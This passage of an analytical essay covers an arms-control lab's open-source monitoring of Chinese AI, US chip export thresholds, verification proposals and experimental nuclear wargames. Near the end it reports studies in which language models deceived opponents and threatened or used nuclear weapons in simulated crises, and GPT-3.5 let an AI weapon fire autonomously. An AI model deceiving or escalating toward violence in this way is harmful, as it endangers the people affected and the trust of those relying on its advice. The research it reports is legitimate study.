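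Public records also disappear. Tencent announced GameGen-O, a game-generating model, in September 2024, but the model's website was gone by the time Gupta and colleagues wrote about it, so they relied on an archived copy. A later paper by the model's researchers no longer mentioned Tencent.

The method avoids the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman identified, in which inspection exposes the inspected state to attack, because the developer has already decided that the code is safe to publish. But this advantage may not last, because companies would have good reason to publish less if the US government began to punish others based on their published code. The method is probably most useful for following general trends, such as a shift to Chinese-made chips, which the authors suggest as a future use.

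Studying Tencent's code is also monitoring rather than verification in the arms-control sense. China never agreed to the export controls, so the code could not show whether China was keeping a promise.

### A naval dataset left online

The lab had already tried something similar with military AI. In August 2023 its researchers found a Chinese dataset of 608 pictures of warships, mostly American destroyers, on a website for sharing training data. Boxes marked the ships' radars and missile launchers. The dataset was called Zhousidun, or "Zeus's Shield", the Chinese nickname for the American Aegis combat system. In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) trained a common image-recognition model on it to see what the Chinese navy could do with such data.

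The team scored the model from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the marked parts and raising fewer false alarms. It scored 0.926 on 51 pictures held back from the same collection. The team then tested it on images of a computer-generated destroyer at sea, viewed from many angles, and the score fell to 0.45. The model found only 26% of the parts in these images, though 87% of its detections were correct. It found 18% from angles like a satellite's.

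The paper concludes that no military would be likely to use the model as it stands, but that it would be a good starting point for anyone with a few real photographs to add. The first conclusion is well supported, although a model trained on photographs may do badly on computer graphics for reasons that would not matter at sea. The second is a guess, because the researchers did not add real photographs and try again.

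Conclusions about China from the collection are much less certain. The account name points to ShanghaiTech University, but the authors write that its creator could have been an academic, a navy scientist or an undergraduate hoping to impress an employer. They assume that the Chinese military uses much the same public software as everyone else, which is plausible but untested. They also think somebody published the data by accident, and governments cannot rely on such accidents when they plan how to monitor rivals.

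### Did the chip controls fail?

*Whack-a-Chip: The Futility of Hardware-Centric Export Controls* argues that better software helped Tencent train an excellent model, Hunyuan-Large, on the H20, a chip that Washington considered harmless. *Whack-a-Chip* puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. Hunyuan-Large is a "mixture of experts", a design that gets more out of a fixed computing budget by dividing the model into specialised parts. Tencent also used the compact number format and a Microsoft tool that spreads a model across many chips.

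That last figure is wrong by the measure that matters to regulators. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, adopted a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can theoretically perform each second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already count this way, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card performs 330.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285. That is over the limit of 4,800, so Nvidia made a slightly weaker version for China.

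*BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre company Introl, gives the speeds of two newer chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H100 has the same processor as the H200 but less memory, so its TPP is practically identical. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a forum post, describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20, which allows a rough estimate of the H20's TPP.

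| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 165 (estimate) | about 2,600 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 |

The H20 therefore has about a sixth of the H100's processing power, not three-quarters. The three-quarters figure came from a technology news article whose headline put the H20's performance 28% below the H100's. The gap can be that small on some tasks, because the H20 has more memory than the usual H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and memory often limits a chip's performance. But training a large model also takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the H20 does much more slowly.

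The correction makes Tencent's achievement look more impressive and the controls less futile. On paper, a company would need six H20s to match the arithmetic of one H100, and would also have to pay for the electricity and networking. Gupta and colleagues do not report how many chips Tencent used or for how long, so readers cannot tell from their paper how much the restriction hindered the company. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had described the aim as keeping "as large a lead as possible", and a control can serve that aim even if it does not prevent any model from being built. American companies can also use the same software techniques on faster chips.

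The Hunyuan-Large case is therefore better evidence of a badly chosen threshold than of a failed policy. A limit on arithmetic alone let through a chip with generous memory, and regulators can add a limit on memory. The paper's stronger point is that regulators will have to keep revising the limits, because Nvidia will design a new chip just below each one and Chinese developers will learn to make the most of it. Hardware controls therefore take continual work to maintain, but that doesn't make them futile.

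### Chip rules since the Tencent study

The US government has since changed its policy several times. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that they could resume. The lab's paper came out five months before the halt, but it cites earlier reports that the H20 might be restricted next, so the timing is not evidence that the paper influenced the decision.

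In January 2026 the government opened the way for the much faster H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips sold to China with a TPP below 21,000. The rule also caps memory speed at 6,500 gigabytes a second, so it no longer relies on processing power alone. The MI325X, with a TPP of 20,800, falls just under the TPP limit, and the rule lists it as an example of a chip that qualifies. The government seems to have set the threshold to fit an existing product, whereas the H20 was designed to fit an existing threshold.

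Beijing then became an obstacle too. In July a US commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that China grants case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. That month Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

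All this makes it hard to judge the controls by the quality of Chinese models, which in late 2026 are some months behind the best American ones. Two governments now restrict the supply of chips. Better software could also help explain why the gap is so small, as could Chinese developers' practice of training models on the outputs of American ones.

Besides counting chips, the newer rules require checks on the chips and their users. Under the January rule, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer has to screen its remote customers. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that in mid-November the government also began requiring overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify who is using their chips. The government is collecting these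 records to enforce its own restrictions, but an arms-control inspector would want much the same information.

### Verification with the developer's help

The RAND and Oxford reports are much more hopeful than the lab about hardware, because they assume that governments will cooperate. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check a large computing project, each of which could eventually work on its own. Security features inside the chips could record what they do. Separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips or measure the chips' power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. Baker and colleagues include the kind of public information the lab uses only as a supplement, alongside satellite images.

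The methods that rely on people could start soonest, but a state might limit knowledge of a violation to a few loyal employees. The technical methods need more research before they could withstand determined cheating.

Harack and colleagues sketch a system that would protect secrets as well. Every declared computation would produce a short code that commits the developer to the exact data and software used, without revealing either. The developer would later bring the data and software to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and inspected. Computers there would check that the originals matched the codes and complied with the agreed rules, and only the result would leave the centre. The Oxford team judge that such rules for data centres cannot be verified today but could be within about five years, with serious effort. Their plan addresses the monitoring trade-off directly,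 but both rivals would have to trust a data centre that held their most valuable secrets.

The lab's criticism of size thresholds does not refute any of this. The Oxford team assume from the start that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites. The RAND researchers accept that proving a model used less than a certain amount of computation would not prove it safe. Both teams study whether inspectors could check compliance with a rule. The lab raises the separate question of whether the rule would be worth checking, and a useful agreement needs a rule that meets both tests.

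The main gap in verification is small projects. The RAND methods are for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and RAND's researchers admit that dangerous uses may need fewer. The Oxford team expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work. Gupta and colleagues trained their warship detector on 557 pictures with ten Nvidia P100s, a chip two generations older than the A100, so an inspector looking for giant data centres would have missed the project.

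## Wargames and the effect of AI on nuclear risk

The lab uses wargames to study how leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis with AI advising them, which data centre inspections can't show. History offers little evidence, since only one country has ever used nuclear weapons in war, and no other country had any at the time. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, including Reddie and the Berkeley nuclear engineer Bethany Goldblum, argue that crises are too complicated to model from theory alone and too rare to supply the data for a statistical model, a problem they call the "complexity-scarcity gap".

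### Changing one thing at a time

In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) argue that most wargames cannot answer the questions officials bring to them. A game in which former officials talk through a Baltic crisis may show what information they would want. But organisers usually run such a game only once, so nobody can tell whether the outcome was due to the weapon under study or to the particular players. Many games also rely on a "white cell", a group of organisers who decide the result of each move. At worst, the white cell could steer the game towards a result the sponsor wants, such as a case for a new weapon.

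Their remedy is the experimental wargame. Researchers randomly assign players to two groups and run the same game many times, with one difference between the groups. For example, to find out whether decision-support algorithms make nuclear command more dangerous, they would compare how often crises escalate with and without the algorithms.

One-off games have still changed policy. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game helped turn US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled, although a single game could not establish that escalation is uncontrollable.

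Experiments also have drawbacks. In *Wargames as Data*, Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) describe a "trilemma" between realism, players' engagement and the usefulness of the data. Realistic details make it hard to tell what caused a decision, and some are dull. A player who has to choose rations for thousands of soldiers may stop caring about the war. More options make a game more absorbing, but researchers then need to run more games to find a statistically reliable effect. If they simplify the game too much, bored players may choose at random.

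Wargame designers can script the opponent's moves or have players make them, and two cyber wargames show the effects of each choice. In the International Crisis War Game, which studies cyberattacks on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), experts spend three hours playing the cabinet of a fictional country. The designers script the enemy's moves in advance, which makes sessions easy to compare, but nothing the players do in the first round affects the second. In Island Intercept, players representing the United States and China fight over Taiwan and must deal with the consequences of each other's moves, but they may act out their own idea of how Beijing behaves.

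Reddie and colleagues call wargames "something of a Goldilocks method" because surveys leave out interaction between rivals and computer models leave out people. This is a reasonable hope, but they design wargames themselves and have argued for it rather than tested it.

### The SIGNAL experiment

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) reports the main test of the method. The experiment, which did not involve AI, tested whether leaders are more likely to use nuclear weapons if they have "tailored" ones, which produce a small explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables equipment. Supporters say these weapons make deterrence more credible. Critics fear that leaders will find them easier to use, and that an enemy who sees a missile coming will not know which kind of warhead it carries.

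Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues from the national laboratories built SIGNAL, an online game, partly with money from the agency that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. Three players run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons. They score points over five rounds by building towns and bases, gathering resources and holding territory. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, and Orange has only conventional forces.

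In each round, players first place tokens on the map to signal where they might act, and lay action cards face down. Opponents can see from a card's colour that it is nuclear, but not which nuclear weapon it is, the same ambiguity that worries critics about real warheads. Players then decide which cards to use. A high-yield weapon permanently destroys six hexagons, and a low-yield weapon destroys one.

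The data cover 425 games. In 209 of them, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had tailored weapons. The 1,275 players came from a convenience sample (people the researchers could easily reach), a Berkeley campus laboratory, and Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay).

Reddie and Goldblum estimated the probability *p* that someone would use a nuclear weapon in a game with this equation:

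log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*

Here *x* is 1 if the players had tailored weapons and 0 if they did not. The estimate for *b*₀ was 0.981, so players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games without tailored weapons. The estimate for *b*₁ was 0.021, so the figure for games with tailored weapons was also about 73%. The other percentages below are calculated from the paper's coefficients in the same way.

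| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | Tailored weapons added | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 73% | 73% | No |
| Game: any nuclear use, last round left out | 61% | 66% | No |
| Game: high-yield use | 71% | 69% | No |
| Survey: recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% | Yes |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 33% | 20% | Yes |
| Survey: nuclear use as top recommendation | 9% | 15% | No |

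The game therefore found no effect, though it could easily have missed one. With about 200 games in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a fall in nuclear use of about eight percentage points to a rise of about nine. The paper's separate analysis of individual players does not reduce this uncertainty, because its coefficients for nuclear use match the game results to three decimal places, with exactly twice the sample. Either both nuclear players used nuclear weapons in every game in which one did, or the analysis counts each game's outcome twice.

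The survey gave 208 people a similar crisis in three stages: a rival's plan for a military base nearby, a cyberattack from an unknown source, and a nuclear threat. Respondents advised their leader and could recommend any number of responses. Those with tailored weapons were about twice as likely to recommend a nuclear strike, but less likely to recommend a high-yield one. This suggests people treat smaller weapons partly as a substitute for larger ones.

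Some of the survey effect may come from the list of options. Respondents with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to tick, and ticking any one counted as recommending nuclear use. The effect was weaker among top recommendations, which fits the possibility that some respondents were just adding a nuclear option to a long list. Goldblum and Reddie later wrote that they had found "some support" for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. Only the survey provides statistically reliable support, even though they built the game because they considered surveys too detached from real decisions.

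### Players with nothing to lose

SIGNAL's players used a nuclear weapon in nearly three-quarters of their games, whereas no leader has used one since 1945, through decades of crises. The game's designers gave points for relative success to encourage competition, and nuclear strikes in the game removed hexagons from play and killed no one.

Unlike a president in a real crisis, players knew when the game would end and that nobody could retaliate afterwards. Without the last round, the share of games with nuclear use in the high-yield group falls from 73% to 61%, which shows how far the rules shaped behaviour.

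Reddie and Goldblum answer part of this objection by comparing two groups that played under the same artificial conditions. If detachment raises both groups' willingness to use nuclear weapons equally, the difference between them is still informative. But detachment may hide the effect under study. Critics fear tailored weapons partly because lower casualties could weaken the moral taboo against nuclear use. That weakening is hard to measure in a game whose players have little sense of the taboo to begin with.

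Using experts might help, but researchers disagree about how much. Some at RAND have argued that research on strategic decisions needs senior policymakers, while the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found few differences between elites and the public. In SIGNAL, each extra player who had worked in national security raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use by about 40%, a statistically significant result. But it made no clear difference to nuclear use overall, and the analysis tested so many characteristics that one or two would probably appear significant by chance. In lecture slides, Reddie (2024) still listed the choice between elite and ordinary players as an open question, along with games that combine people and machines.

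### How AI could raise the danger

In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss AI and nuclear risk. According to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), AI is already part of some nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Participants thought the danger depended heavily on how AI was used, and they worried more about its use in advising a president than in weapons research.

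Early-warning systems combine signals from satellites and radars to detect attacks. AI could do this faster and may detect things that analysts miss, but it could also mistakenly report incoming missiles. No country has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so designers would have to train and test the software largely on simulations.

People may also trust the machine too much, as a naval officer did in 1988 when he deferred to the Aegis system and his ship shot down an Iranian airliner. Rautenbach gives a more recent example, Lavender, which generated lists of targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Unnamed intelligence officers said that checking a target sometimes took only 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified. Checks that short would add almost nothing to the machine's decision, even if a person formally approved every strike.

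Speed adds to the nuclear risk from AI. One panellist at the roundtable argued that delay can be useful in a nuclear crisis, because slow human channels such as diplomacy give both sides time to hold back. If AI shortens each step, a government may feel obliged to act just as quickly. The Pentagon has adopted an "AI-first" strategy and describes AI adoption as a race.

The fourth danger can arise even if the AI makes no mistakes. Nuclear states hide some of their weapons, typically on submarines and mobile launchers, so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. AI that could find those weapons by sifting sensor data would make a first strike more tempting. The other side, afraid of losing its weapons, would have a reason to use them early or build more. Strategic stability, in which rivals have little incentive to do either, could suffer even if the AI couldn't find the weapons, as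 long as their owner believed it could.

These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured how large the effects would be. Participants also pointed out that AI could lower some risks, for example by finding weaknesses in computer systems before an enemy does. The policy options in the roundtable report include explicit limits on AI in launch decisions, special testing for nuclear uses and gradual confidence-building measures. The lab also favors the last option, though the report does not attribute it to the lab.

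### The lab's own record on AI in NC3

The lab has published much less on this subject than its interests suggest. Founders Pledge names no report or recommendation from the lab scholars' work with the State Department. The Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance lists the lab's publications up to early 2024, and none of the titles mentions AI in nuclear command. Goldblum and Reddie described the experiment that would test decision-support algorithms, but no results from such an experiment have appeared. The institute does report that the lab uses table-top exercises to train American military and security officials.

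The lab's project with the Future of Life Institute on American and Chinese AI development, announced in October 2025, has no published results either. The institute's *2025 Grants* page does not list the project, but the institute lists many of that year's other awards elsewhere. The lab's announcement is the only evidence for it.

Reddie has another link to the institute's work through the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026), on which he was senior adviser. The Future of Life Institute had given the federation $1.5 million for work on AI and global risks, including nuclear deterrence, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*. Reddie's role is evidence of his standing in the field, but readers can't tell from the report which of its ideas came from him.

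Other researchers have taken up the method. Rautenbach wants governments to fund experimental wargames on AI advice in nuclear crises and describes the same balance between realism, engagement and analysis. *When the world's at stake*, a September 2026 article in War on the Rocks, calls for controlled, repeated games with AI players and cites Goldblum and Reddie on the different types of wargame. Both are proposals for research, and neither shows that a government has changed its nuclear plans because of SIGNAL.

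Researchers elsewhere have already run experiments on AI, including crisis games held in early 2023 for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security, and the researchers varied what each player knew about a rival's use of AI. The games therefore tested how people react to an enemy's AI, not how they use advice from their own.

### Experts and language models in the same crisis

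In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared experts directly with language models. The Stanford-led group recruited 107 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia and divided them into 21 teams. The paper cites earlier work by Reddie, Goldblum and others as part of the recent shift towards wargames with larger datasets.

Teams of experts advised an American president during a crisis set in 2026, in which Chinese militia boats surround a US aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. They first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, and the researchers varied its accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the second stage, the weapon killed members of the Chinese militia, and the teams had to respond as China either escalated or tried to keep the status quo. China's behaviour changed the teams' responses, but the crew's training did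 not, and the weapon's accuracy had no statistically reliable effect.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each simulate teams of six in 80 games. GPT-3.5's choices did not differ significantly from the experts' for 13 of the 21 possible actions, compared with eight for GPT-4. However, the study had so few human teams that it could have missed real differences.

GPT-3.5 was notably more willing than the experts to let the weapon fire on its own. It also fired on Chinese vessels in 17 more games out of every 100 when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

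The study is good evidence that those two models were poor substitutes for human advisers, but weaker evidence about AI in 2026, because both models are several generations old. The experts played without AI advice, so the study cannot show how such advice would have changed their decisions.

No repeat of the Stanford game with models from 2025 or 2026 has appeared. The nearest later test, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs. They played 21 games over 329 turns, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The university describes the 95% as the share of crises in which models threatened nuclear strikes, whereas many press reports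 described it as the share in which they used nuclear weapons. Payne went further than the university, writing that "nuclear use was near-universal" and that battlefield weapons were deployed in almost all the games, as Common Dreams reported.

Payne's games had no human players for comparison. Human players used nuclear weapons in 73% of SIGNAL games, so a high figure may reflect the game as much as the player. Payne's percentage and SIGNAL's come from different games, so they don't provide a fair comparison between people and models. By Goldblum and Reddie's own standard, researchers would have to put people through Payne's crises before concluding that the models are more dangerous.

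The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame that comes closer to that, in which AI played Russia against a human NATO team in an Arctic conflict. The game was meant to test AI as an opponent, so it does not show what happens when leaders take AI's advice.

### Human control and machine advice

In November 2024 Biden and Xi pledged "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*. The pledge rules out automated launch, which neither government had much reason to want. It does not mention early warning, target selection or the advice a leader hears before deciding. Either president could keep the pledge and still order a strike because of a false alarm from an AI system.

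Several specialists think these indirect effects matter more. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that AI already advises human strategists and will do so more. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation and bargaining under uncertainty. It is still worth settling who or what can authorize a launch, because a mistake would be irreversible, but banning automated launch would leave most of the dangers raised at the roundtable in place.

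The lab's method is well suited to studying AI advice. Researchers could give human teams the same ambiguous warning of an attack, provide half of them with an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and count how often each group checks the warning, waits or fires. The trilemma would still apply. Real decision-support systems are secret, so researchers would have to use an imitation, and officials with the right experience are hard to assemble for hundreds of games. Researchers would also have to work fast, because a newer model could replace the one being tested before a long series of games ended.
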